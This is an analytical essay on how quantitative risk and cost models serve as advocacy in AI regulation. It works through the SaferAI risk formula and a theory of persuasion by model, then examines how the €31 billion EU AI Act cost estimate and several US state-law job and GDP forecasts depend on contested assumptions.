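# Quantitative Risk Models as Advocacy Documents in AI Regulation

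## What a risk model is and how its assumptions set the answer

A risk model is an explicit calculation that turns assumptions about causes, frequencies and harms into an estimate of loss, or of the probability of a loss. Engineers use risk models to judge reactors and aircraft, and banks and insurers use them to decide how much they can afford to lose. In the debate over AI regulation, companies, trade associations, campaign groups and governments also publish risk models, or numbers drawn from them, to argue that a law is needed or that it goes too far. Cost models estimate what a rule would cost in money, jobs or growth. For example, a risk model might estimate the expected deaths from an AI-assisted epidemic, while a cost model might estimate the billions lost to compliance. Governments try to weigh the two in an impact assessment, the official estimate of a proposed rule's costs and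 benefits.

Nearly everyone who publishes such numbers is an interested party, meaning someone who gains or loses by the decision at stake. Interested parties include companies facing fines, campaign groups that depend on donations, and ministries defending their own bills.

### Why AI law asks for risk numbers

*Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, explains why lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have turned to risk regulation rather than relying on injured people to sue. Opaque systems make it hard to prove what caused an injury. Programmers often cannot foresee what a system will do, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to change their behavior. Many of the harms have not happened yet, and American courts are reluctant to hear cases based only on a risk of future harm. Rules that apply before release avoid these obstacles and let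 a regulator influence the design.

A regulator who acts before anyone is hurt has to work with likelihoods, and formal risk analysis defines risk as the likelihood of an event times the measurable harm it would do. Kaminski worries that policy decisions are then mistaken for technical ones. One of her examples is the factor of one hundred that food regulators adopted to apply results from animal studies to people. They chose it largely by judgement, though it looks like a finding.

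Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now explicitly calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks. Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, which is also an interested party because it wants risk modelling at the centre of AI governance.

### The formula and a worked example

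Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, another SaferAI paper, write risk as a product of three terms: how often something sets off a chain of events, the probability that the whole chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. The modeller works this out for each scenario (a certain kind of actor attacking a certain kind of target in a certain way) and adds up the scenarios:

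risk = sum over scenarios of (frequency × probability of success × harm)

The middle term takes the most work to estimate. Modellers usually use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps, gives each a probability and combines them. If an attacker must pass every step, the modeller multiplies the step probabilities. If either of two independent routes is enough, the chance of success is one minus the chance that both fail. The numbers the modeller puts in are called parameters. The model structure is the set of causes and steps the model includes and the way it combines them.

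Suppose fifty criminal groups each try a certain attack four times a year. The attack has six steps, and a group has a 0.5 chance of passing each step it reaches, so its chance of passing all six is 0.5 to the sixth power, or one in 64. The two hundred attempts then produce an average of 3.1 successes a year, and at $1 million of damage each, the expected annual loss is $3.1 million. This is the baseline, what the modeller assumes would happen without the AI system (or, in a cost model, without the rule).

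Suppose an AI assistant raises the groups' chance of success at each step from 0.5 to 0.6. Modellers call this kind of gain uplift, meaning how much an AI system raises a person's chance of causing a given harm above the baseline. Suppose the assistant also saves each group enough time to make eight attempts a year instead of four, and finds victims who lose twice as much.

| | Chance per step | Chance of all six | Attempts a year | Damage per success | Expected loss a year |
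|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 1.6% | 200 | $1 million | $3.1 million |
| Easier steps | 0.6 | 4.7% | 200 | $1 million | $9.3 million |
| Easier steps, more attempts, more damage | 0.6 | 4.7% | 400 | $2 million | $37.3 million |

Raising the probability of each step from 0.5 to 0.6 triples the loss, and the two doublings bring it to about twelve times the baseline. Anyone who accepted 0.5 would find it hard to call 0.6 absurd, and the doublings look just as modest.

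Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers, a cybersecurity expert, by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and showed only that he could spot numbers that look wrong. He could easily miss small changes that push every number in the same direction.

### Ranges, simulation and tests

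Nobody knows the exact probability that a step succeeds, so careful modellers use a range. Data on harm from AI are scarce, so these ranges mostly come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from experts. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, experts make estimates alone, discuss them, and then revise them, and the modellers combine the revised estimates. For each parameter, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, and states how confident they are that the true value lies in that range.

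A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws one value for every input, calculates the outcome, and repeats this many times. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes this as the usual procedure for scenario models. Claims like "a one in ten chance of losing more than a billion dollars" come from counting how often the simulated loss passes a given sum. The simulation carries the uncertainty in the inputs through to the result, but it does not show that the input ranges were right or that no step is missing. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give undue weight to numbers that look precise.

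A risk model can be tested in two ways. Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see how much the result changes. Outsiders can do this properly only with an executable model, a working file or code that they can run with their own inputs. Validation means comparing a model's predictions with what happened. For AI there is little to compare them with so far, as Murray and colleagues concede. They do say that a model's parameters and variables need review if it predicts a tenfold increase in damage and consistent yearly figures show no change.

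### Where a modeller can move the number

The baseline comes first because everything else is a change from it. When a model multiplies the probabilities of six steps, raising each from 0.5 to 0.6 triples the risk, while raising each from 0.2 to 0.3 increases it more than elevenfold, from a much smaller start. In a cost model, the baseline determines how much of the spending firms would have done anyway, so a testing requirement adds little cost for a company that already tests its products.

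Scope is often a single parameter, such as the share of AI systems a law covers, and the total changes in proportion to it. In a risk model, scope is the choice of scenarios. Murray and colleagues list actors, targets and attack methods that would make 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they choose a few based on historical record, plausibility and how much AI could help. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks, but argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the twelve months they consider.

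A model's structure can matter more than any parameter. If the probability of success at each step rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the estimated risk about doubles when the attack is described in four steps, triples in six and rises sixfold in ten. No number of steps is neutral. Finer steps are easier to estimate one by one, as Murray and colleagues explain, but they leave out routes that an expert judging the attack as a whole would have implicitly taken into account.

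Multiplication also requires that each figure be the chance of passing a step *given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones*, and it is easy to use an average instead. Suppose half of the attackers are skilled and pass each step 80% of the time, while the rest pass 20% of the time. The average per step is still 0.5. But the chance that a randomly chosen attacker completes all six steps is 13%, about eight times the one in 64 calculated from the averages, because nearly all the attackers who reach step six are skilled. A modeller can include skill as a shared cause of success at each step, but models usually still omit some links. Murray and colleagues, for example, do not connect the number of attackers to their chance of success, although they expect better odds to attract more attackers.

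The answer also depends on which point in a range an author reports. Suppose one attack most likely causes $1 million in damage, with a minimum of $0.5 million and a maximum of $10 million. A common averaging rule, which Murray and colleagues use for quantities of this kind, adds the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divides by six. The result is $2.4 million. An author can defend $1 million as the most likely figure or $2.4 million as the average, and one who wants to alarm readers can report $10 million. Estimates can also be too low. Murray and colleagues say that their own ranges probably understate the total where rare, enormous losses dominate, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

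Experts disagree, so a model's result depends on whom the modeller asks and how their answers are combined. If one expert puts a probability at 0.1% and another at 10%, the average is about 5%, but the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 1%. Expert panels also differ. When SaferAI researchers tested a language model as a substitute for human experts, its estimates agreed closely with one of the two human groups they compared it with.

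Even an unlikely event becomes likely over a long enough time horizon. A 1% chance each year comes to about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. When the losses are far in the future, the result also depends on the modeller's discount rate.

Finally, someone chooses which result to put in the headline. In the worked example, the chance of at least one successful attack in a given year is 96% before the AI assistant arrives and more than 99.9% with the easier steps. Quoting the same calculation correctly, a company could report that AI hardly changes the chance of an attack, and a campaign group could report that AI triples the losses.

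### Persuasion by model

*Using Models to Persuade* (2019), by the Harvard Business School economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam, presents a theory of why an audience accepts one account over another. Most economic work on persuasion deals with what people disclose, but this paper starts from an audience that already has the data. The persuader supplies an interpretation, a "model" in a wider sense than a risk model, and the audience adopts whichever interpretation on offer makes the data most probable.

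In their running example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. The entrepreneur's chance of success was in fact the same throughout. An investor who assumes this, but starts with no idea what that chance is, should give the sixth company a 57% chance of success. The persuader claims that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80%. The investor accepts this false account because it fits the record better, giving the observed results a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% under the true account.

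The need to fit the record also limits the persuader. An account that makes the past look unsurprising gives the audience little reason to change its mind, so the accounts that move people furthest tend to fit worst. Competition makes this limit stricter. If a second persuader wants the investor to stay out, and the investor is open to any interpretation, the only stable outcome is that the investor predicts 50%, the belief held before seeing the record. If either side moved the investor away from 50%, the other could win by offering an account in which the record was bound to turn out as it did and therefore shows nothing. In earlier theories, where rivals compete by disclosing facts, competition often pushes the audience towards the truth, but here it need not. Only evidence closed to interpretation still counts. In the paper's courtroom example, that includes blood on the defendant's hands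 but not a weak alibi.

The theory is also discouraging for honest advocates. A persuader facing a fully open-minded investor can push the forecast to 99% if the opponent states the true account, but only to 76% if the opponent reaches the right conclusion through a false account that fits better.

Laboratory evidence partly supports the central assumption. *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026) found that the most common way participants updated their beliefs was to give full weight to the best-fitting model, though some spread their weight over several. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) extends the theory to a persuader who supplies a set of interpretations in advance, without knowing what the audience will observe, and applies it to lobbying, among other things.

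Applied to AI law, the theory predicts that a legislator who hears an industry cost model and a campaigner's risk model, both built on the same thin record, may end up with the beliefs she started with. The prediction could fail for two reasons. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the audience cannot come up with its own interpretations, which does not describe a regulator whose staff can rebuild the model. And the AI risks most in dispute have hardly any record to fit, so fitting the data does little to constrain anyone's estimates.

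### Interest, error and honest disagreement

If a party has a stake in a risk model's result, that is a reason to suspect that its modeling choices lean one way and to check them, but it is not evidence that any of them is wrong. To show that, a critic has to find the bad parameter or the missing step. The interested party may also know the most, as a company does about its own compliance costs.

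Results vary widely even when analysts have no client. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. More than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained even after Breznau and colleagues coded every decision they could identify in each team's work.

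The organisers had asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or looser. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, re-examined 71 of the teams and reported that those in favour of immigration found more positive effects, and those against it more negative ones. Five research design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, then traced the result to a coding error that in effect left out 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the hypothesis. After they corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also ran 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect in 81, according to a blog post on their comment, *No evidence of ideological bias in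 immigration research*. Borjas and Breznau have rejected the criticism, and the dispute is open.

Those researchers had dozens of teams analyze identical data, with everyone's opinions recorded beforehand, and they still cannot agree whether motive shaped the results. A reader with a single consultant's report and a guess about who paid for it is in a much worse position to judge motive, but can still check the inputs and the structure and ask for the working file.

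## The €31 billion estimate for the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, but most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI used to screen job applicants, assess students or run critical infrastructure. Suppliers of these systems must check their training data, keep records, inform users, provide for human oversight, and make sure the systems are accurate and robust. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Three months later, a think tank published a cost model with a headline figure of €31 billion. The model's main inputs came from a public study, so anyone can rebuild it.

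### The headline and its author

In July 2021 Benjamin Mueller estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. In the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. He added that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 to comply with the Act for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits.

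Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that the trade publication Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. ITIF's funders include large technology companies, which would have to comply with the Act. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) advised readers to look up the think tank's board members before taking its report at face value.

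### Where the 17% comes from

Mueller took his figures from a study that the Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) assumes an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. It lists the tasks that the Act's five main requirements would create and estimates how many minutes each would take, using standard tables from the German statistical office. The tasks come to about 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Adding €500 for data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time over a year brings the total to €29,277, which is 17.22% of the development cost.

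The estimate starts with forecasts of the AI market and assumes that the EU will account for 22% of it. It divides the EU share by €170,000 to get a number of systems, then multiplies by a compliance cost of €29,277 per system. This is the same as taking 17.22% of the whole EU market. Under the higher of the two forecasts, the EU market reaches €66 billion in 2025, or about 390,000 systems, and compliance costs €11.4 billion that year. The yearly costs for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion.

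The think tank's headline figure was therefore an intermediate result in a calculation by Renda and colleagues, who went on to assume that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk. They also subtracted the business-as-usual baseline. By 2025, this reduced the cost per system by 36%, to €18,629, or 11% of the system's price. Finally, they estimated the cost of conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules before it goes on sale.

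| Assumptions | EU cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, higher market forecast | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, lower market forecast | €13.6 billion |
| 10% of systems, higher forecast | €3.1 billion |
| 10% of systems, higher forecast, business as usual deducted | €2.4 billion |
| The same, with conformity assessment added | €4.4 billion |

The share of systems covered accounts for nearly all of the gap. In September 2021, CEPS published a correction, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, objecting that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI investment and to firms that already met some of the requirements. CEPS called the result "grossly exaggerated".

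CEPS also pointed out that Mueller had credited his figures to the Commission's impact assessment when they came from the consultants' study. The Commission's own estimate was far lower. Its *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) put compliance costs at €100 million to €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for verification.

The estimate also covered an odd period. Mueller's five years began in 2021, although Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would take effect in 2022. Lawmakers eventually set August 2026 as the starting date for most of the high-risk duties. Firms could have spent money preparing for those duties during Mueller's five years, but none of them applied yet.

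### The fall in investment

The forecast that investment would fall by almost 20% has weaker support. Such a forecast depends on how sharply firms cut investment when costs rise, but Mueller's press release mentions only the "deterrent effect" of compliance costs. Tech Monitor reported the fall as "20%, or €10.9bn", the same sum as the yearly compliance cost, which suggests that he counted each euro spent on compliance as a euro of lost AI investment.

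The two claims also weaken each other. Firms that abandon a high-risk product do not pay to make it comply, and Renda and colleagues noted that a shift of investment away from the regulated market would lower the total compliance cost. If investment falls by a fifth, compliance costs should therefore be smaller than a forecast for the full market implies.

### Mueller's defence

Mueller told Tech Monitor that the Commission had picked the 10% figure "arbitrarily". By his count, the sectors the law treats as high-risk make up as much as 35% of the European economy. A Commission official answered that the law did not treat every AI application in those sectors as high-risk. CEPS gave the example of education, where the proposal covered only systems that assess students or decide who is admitted.

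Even if Mueller is right that 35% of AI systems would be high-risk, his headline figure is wrong. The €31.3 billion estimate assumes that every AI system in Europe is high-risk, which he never argued. Applying his 35% share reduces it to about €11 billion.

His other defence, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), was that his figure includes the cost of setting up a quality management system, the documented procedures that a company follows when it designs and checks its products. The €400,000 for a small firm does include that cost, but the €31 billion cannot, because 17% of all projected investment already accounts for the whole amount.

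He was right that the Commission had left the cost out. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had quality management in place, so including it would be "misleading". In the impact assessment, officials made that argument for products that already go through outside checks, such as medical devices, and for remote biometric identification. But the proposal required a quality management system from every provider of high-risk AI, including a start-up that sells hiring software and has never had a product inspected. Renda and colleagues thought that small firms were less likely to have one and that the upfront cost could keep some of them out of the market. By their figures, setting up a system and getting a first product through costs €193,000 to €330,000, followed by €71,400 a year. If a thousand firms had to start from nothing, they would together spend €0.2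 billion to €0.3 billion at the outset, about as much as the Commission expected the entire industry to spend on compliance in a year.

The official estimate was low for other reasons too. The Commission counted only three of the five requirements, which came to about €10,000 per system, and then cut that to between €6,000 and €7,000 to exclude work companies would do anyway. It left out accuracy and robustness because companies need a working product regardless, and human oversight because the cost falls on the system's users. Users still have to pay for that oversight, which officials put at €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticised the Commission for leaving out some categories of cost.

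Mueller raised a good objection to the business-as-usual deduction, asking why the law was needed if firms already did most of this work. The Commission replied that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". Even if that is so, the more firms already do, the less the law changes, so a government that deducts existing practice from the costs should also deduct it from the benefits. The 36% deduction was also poorly supported. Renda and colleagues inferred how prepared each sector was from its use of data in 2016, capped the saving at half of the cost, and assumed that other sectors would catch up with the IT industry on a schedule the researchers chose.

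### The €400,000 for a small firm

The figure of about €400,000 is the sum of the highest set-up cost, €330,050, and a year's upkeep, €71,400. Both amounts came from a health software specialist at Philips, who was describing a company with 100 employees and no quality management system. Mueller applied the total to a firm with up to 50 employees. Renda and colleagues had separately estimated the first-year cost for a firm of that size at €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if it already had a system to upgrade.

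Mueller's claim that €400,000 would consume 40% of profits implies a profit of €1 million. A cost of €319,000 would take 32% of that profit in the first year, and upkeep would take about 7% in later years. The first-year cost is still serious for a small company, and it is the strongest part of his case, provided the reader knows that it describes a firm starting from scratch.

### How good is the 10%?

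Nobody had counted high-risk systems, and Renda and colleagues wrote that the actual proportion was "unknown". The Commission put it at 5% to 15%, reasoning that high-risk uses would be exceptional, before legislators had settled the list of those uses. The five-year cost before deductions is €1.6 billion at 5% coverage, €4.7 billion at 15% and €6.3 billion at 20%.

The true cost could be higher for several reasons. Renda and colleagues assumed that high-risk systems cost the same as other AI systems, but AI for a hospital or a power grid may well cost more than average, in which case 10% of systems would account for more than 10% of spending. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, argued that the draft defined AI so broadly that it would cover a wide range of software. Renda and colleagues also excluded legal advice, for which firms reported rates of €250 to €1,600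 an hour, and most of the experts at one of their workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI staff.

Other choices may have made the estimate too high. Market value is a crude guide to how many systems developers build, since one product can have many buyers. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes a later study of small firms that used research and development spending as an alternative in the same kind of model. CEPS conceded that researchers could reasonably challenge the 10% figure. A critic who argued for 20% and included the costs of quality management and lawyers could have made a respectable case for an estimate several times larger than the Commission's.

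### The 17% in American lobbying

The 17% figure had appeared without its conditions before Mueller used it. In their conclusion, Renda and colleagues wrote that compliance would cost roughly 17% of total AI investment, and explained the 10% coverage only in the next sentence. The legal news service DataGuidance put the unqualified figure in a headline.

Four years later The App Association (2025), a US trade group, used the figure in a paper to urge Congress to override state AI laws. It wrote that compliance makes up 17.22% of the total cost of building an AI system "subject to regulation". This correctly limits the figure to regulated systems but leaves out the adjustment for compliance work that companies would do anyway. It also misstates the percentage, because Renda and colleagues added the 17.22% to the €170,000 cost of building a system. As a share of the total including compliance,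 the figure is 14.7%. The group says that Colorado's AI law closely resembles the EU's, so the comparison has some basis there, but many state laws have quite different requirements.

By January 2026 the figure was appearing without any conditions. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Fortune, 2026) cites "industry estimates" that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. It names no study, but the number matches the European one. Other estimates used in the fight over state AI laws come from different sources.

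### DIGITALEUROPE and the delay

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies in Europe, used a more careful-looking number in *The Executive Brief* (2025). Citing the 2021 study, it put the annual cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion, "assuming 10% of AI products are subject to it". The same document asked the EU to delay the high-risk requirements until at least a year after the relevant technical standards came out.

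The study does use the 10% assumption, but €3.3 billion is its upper estimate for the global AI industry in 2025, which assumes that the rules would apply to a tenth of all AI systems, including those never sold in Europe. The EU estimate, on the same page, is €347 million to €726 million. Adding conformity assessment raises the upper EU estimate to €1.45 billion, still less than half of what DIGITALEUROPE reported. The mistake is easy to make, because the study's executive summary gives the global total and the EU figure appears only later.

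*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) repeated the €3.3 billion figure without the 10% condition. Bonefeld-Dahl is DIGITALEUROPE's director general, and her article appeared in March 2026, when legislators were debating changes to the Act. Its headline used the old €31 billion figure, and its text included the forecast of a 20% fall in investment.

Mueller also wrote that a 50-person company making AI for machinery, medical devices or radio equipment would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. The €320,000 is the study's upper estimate for a firm with no quality management system, but firms in these industries are more likely to have one because they already work under strict product safety rules. Her note breaks the €600,000 into €300,000 of annual operating costs, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff, so half of this "initial" cost recurs every year.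 DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) used the same range and credited the lower figure to the Commission's impact assessment, repeating Mueller's mix-up.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU rules on AI, data and cybersecurity, and said its wider digital package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That total covers much more than the AI Act, so it can't be used to check the industry's figures.

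The amendment to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In March, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) had called for a quick, separate law to postpone them. The cost estimates may have helped the campaign, but the case for delay did not depend on them. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argued for at least twelve more months because most of the roughly 35 technical standards would be ready only at the end of 2025 or in early 2026. It added that a company can need six to twelve months to put a single standard into practice.

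## Forecasts of lost jobs and growth in the fight over US state AI laws

The fight over AI law in the United States is largely about whether the states or Congress should write it. States have passed AI laws while Congress has debated, and technology companies and business groups want Congress to preempt those laws, meaning override them and block new ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The US Chamber of Commerce backed the moratorium, while 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

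Supporters of preemption tried again that November, hoping to attach it to the annual defence bill, and this time they had more estimates to cite. Most of the American estimates start from an assumed percentage, unlike the EU's 17% overhead figure, which at least started from a list of tasks and the hours each would take.

### The $600 billion from preemption

The largest figure came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies that would have to comply with the state laws. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion through 2035, with $561 billion from extra tax revenue and $39 billion from cheaper government contracts.

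Wagener estimated the tax revenue from a forecast of AI's effect on the whole economy. He listed four such forecasts and used the lowest, from the budget modellers at Penn Wharton, who expect AI to raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He assumed the gain would build steadily over the decade, from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035, for a total of about $3.2 trillion. Federal taxes usually bring in 17.3% of GDP, which on that total comes to $561 billion.

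Wagener's table uses the official GDP forecast as the column without any gain from AI and labels the column with the full gain "GDP With Federal Preemption of State AI Regs". His baseline therefore assumes that state laws cancel the entire economic benefit of AI. Yet he writes that without preemption only "most of" the benefits would arrive after the ten-year window.

The sentence Wagener quotes from Penn Wharton does not make the gain depend on preemption. Penn Wharton published its forecast in September 2025, when states had, by Wagener's count, already enacted 131 AI laws that year. The Congressional Budget Office, whose GDP forecast he used as the baseline, has since included some productivity growth from AI in its projections, though state AI laws remain in force.

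Preemption would bring in about $56 billion in taxes over the decade if state laws cost the country a tenth of the gain from AI, and $140 billion if they cost a quarter. Wagener calls his estimate conservative because he started with the most cautious forecast, but the share of the gain that state laws destroy matters just as much, and he set it at 100% without discussing it. He gives reasons why the share might be more than zero, but doesn't quantify them: companies would release products later, each state would become a smaller market, and insurers would charge more for legal risk.

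His description of the laws is also exaggerated. He expects each state to pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws". But the Common Sense Institute, which is on the same side, counted only four states with a general AI law. Most of the others had passed laws on narrow subjects such as deepfakes and music copyright.

The $39 billion saving on contracts takes fewer steps to calculate. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. CCIA's own survey work found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, and Wagener assumed that uniform rules would raise AI use among contractors by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% productivity gain, or $39 billion if contractors pass on all the savings. But this calculation is valid only if 20 more of every 100 workers start using AI. If half already use it, a 20% increase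 adds only 10 of every 100, and the saving falls to $19.5 billion.

Wagener wants official budget scores to include the whole $600 billion, and suggests that it could pay for a $2,500 cheque to every adult citizen. A budget score would also have to count spending, which he leaves out. Faster productivity growth automatically raises Social Security benefits, because they depend on lifetime earnings (Reason, 2026). An economist writing in the Washington Examiner used his own budget model to simulate a jump in productivity and found that the added interest payments and health spending exceeded the extra tax revenue.

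### From 328 jobs to 40,000 in Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first broad state AI law. It covers AI that helps make "consequential" decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan, an apartment or medical treatment. Developers must document their systems. Businesses that use these systems must assess them every year for discrimination, tell people when AI is involved, and let people appeal decisions.

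Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025), in *Unintended Costs*, estimated what this would do to the state's economy. They wrote for the Common Sense Institute, a research group that business leaders helped to found and that calls itself "a leading voice for free enterprise". They used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies. The analyst sets the size of a change, such as higher costs or lower investment, and REMI calculates its effects on employment and output.

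| Assumption entered into the model | Jobs lost in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Venture capital investment grows 17% less | 328 |
| Venture capital investment grows 39.6% less | 764 |
| The whole technology sector adds 40% less to growth | 30,359 |
| Production costs rise 1% in six industries | about 40,000 |

The 17% comes from research by Jia, Jin and Wagman on venture capital in Europe after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018. It was their lowest estimate of the fall in weekly investment. Young and colleagues forecast that venture capital in Colorado would grow by about $292 million in 2026, then subtracted 17% of that growth, or $50 million. The 39.6% comes from the same research and is the fall in the amount raised in an average deal. Using 39.6% instead of 17% raises the forecast job losses in exact proportion, because nothing else in the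 calculation changed.

Young and colleagues got from 764 jobs to 30,359 by applying the 40% to the whole technology sector, which produces about a fifth of Colorado's GDP. In effect, they assumed that the law would eliminate about 8% of the state's economic growth. The European finding was about investment in young companies. It doesn't show that established software, aerospace or telecoms companies grow 40% more slowly, and Young and colleagues offer no other evidence for this step. They describe 764 as the "more likely" result of the investment calculation, but their key findings include 30,359 and omit both 328 and 764.

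The small estimates of job losses may be too low. The European research measured a fall in total investment, but Young and colleagues subtracted the 17% only from the yearly growth in investment. Applying it to all the venture capital raised in Colorado would have given a loss several times larger. A careful critic of the law could have defended an estimate of thousands of lost jobs.

Young and colleagues estimated the 40,000 lost jobs independently of Europe, by assuming that the law would raise production costs by 1% in finance, property, health care, education, insurance and legal services, and adding up the results. Health care accounts for more than 13,300 of the lost jobs. Young and colleagues say they chose 1% to be conservative, because data were scarce, and to show that "even a minimal cost burden" could do significant harm.

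The one per cent is a large sum because it applies to everything these industries spend, including nurses' wages and hospital drugs. In the same document, Young and colleagues estimated that the law would cost employers $99.4 million a year in extra spending on human resources technology, which would eliminate 1,480 jobs in 2030. If costs and jobs scale in roughly the same way across industries, a loss of 40,000 jobs implies a cost of about $2.7 billion a year. By comparison, the highest estimate by Renda and colleagues for the EU's AI Act, covering all of Europe in 2025, was €1.45 billion.

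The $99.4 million figure is more detailed but not much better supported. Young and colleagues assumed that spending on human resources technology would rise by 10%. They took the 10% from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who found that language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for about 80% of workers. The share of a person's work that AI might affect doesn't show how much a law adds to an employer's software costs.

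There are also plain mistakes. The key findings list $8.9 billion as lost personal income, but the body gives that sum as lost business sales and puts lost income at $4.1 billion. The methodology note calls the GDPR an "AI regulation". Young and colleagues do state clearly that they left out most effects on consumers, whom the law was meant to protect.

### How a 1% assumption became a projection

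The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, campaigns for a single federal standard in place of state AI laws. In *The $38 Billion Mistake*, written for the institute, Longe estimates that strict AI rules would cost Florida $38 billion a year for ten years, along with 54,000 jobs. He assumes that businesses would become 1% less efficient, because red tape would keep them from using AI well, and that individual workers would also become less productive, with the biggest losses among high earners such as lawyers and financial analysts. He gives no figure for the loss in worker productivity and no evidence for the 1%, beyond his opinion that both assumptions are modest.

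The calculation is open to inspection. The institute used OG-USA, an open-source model of the US economy, and Longe refers readers to economist Richard W. Evans's account of the run, *Macroeconomic Costs of AI Regulation in Florida*. Anyone with the skill can rerun the model with half the productivity loss, or a tenth of it.

Some of Longe's prose contradicts his own table of results. He writes of "losing 54,000 jobs every year", which would leave Florida short of 540,000 jobs by 2035 if the losses accumulated. In the table, the gap between employment and the baseline narrows from 64,100 jobs in 2026 to 47,500 in 2035. He also describes a 1.4% yearly fall in wages that compounds, which would put wages about 13% below the baseline by 2035, but the table has them 1.6% below.

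The rules in question are also vague. Longe acknowledges that Florida had taken a "piecemeal approach" and gives the example of a bill that would have required AI tools to provide data about where digital content came from. Such a bill seems unlikely to cost a state nearly 2% of its GDP. In a later article, the James Madison Institute wrote that it had "calculated" the $38 billion, without mentioning either assumption.

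Young and colleagues borrowed the 1% for Colorado. They acknowledged that Longe's result was based solely on an assumption and introduced their own version with "if this were to occur". They defended the 1% by comparing it with forecasts from the IMF, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey, which put the productivity growth from adopting AI at between 0.1% and 1.5%. On that reasoning, regulation would take away about as much as AI is expected to add, which is close to the baseline that Wagener used.

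The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's biggest business lobby, then used the same assumption. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) said that the Common Sense Institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity in Colorado resulting from the law", but the Institute had assumed that decline, not projected it. Crenshaw and Richards used REMI to apply the 1% to the whole country, and estimated losses of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

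Their estimate of the national loss is less than one and a half times Longe's estimate for Florida alone in the same year. If the whole country lost GDP at the rate Longe estimates for Florida, the loss in 2030 would be about $700 billion. Longe's extra assumption about workers accounts for some of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from differences between OG-USA and REMI. So even if everyone agreed on the 1%, the choice of model could change the estimated loss by a factor of more than ten.

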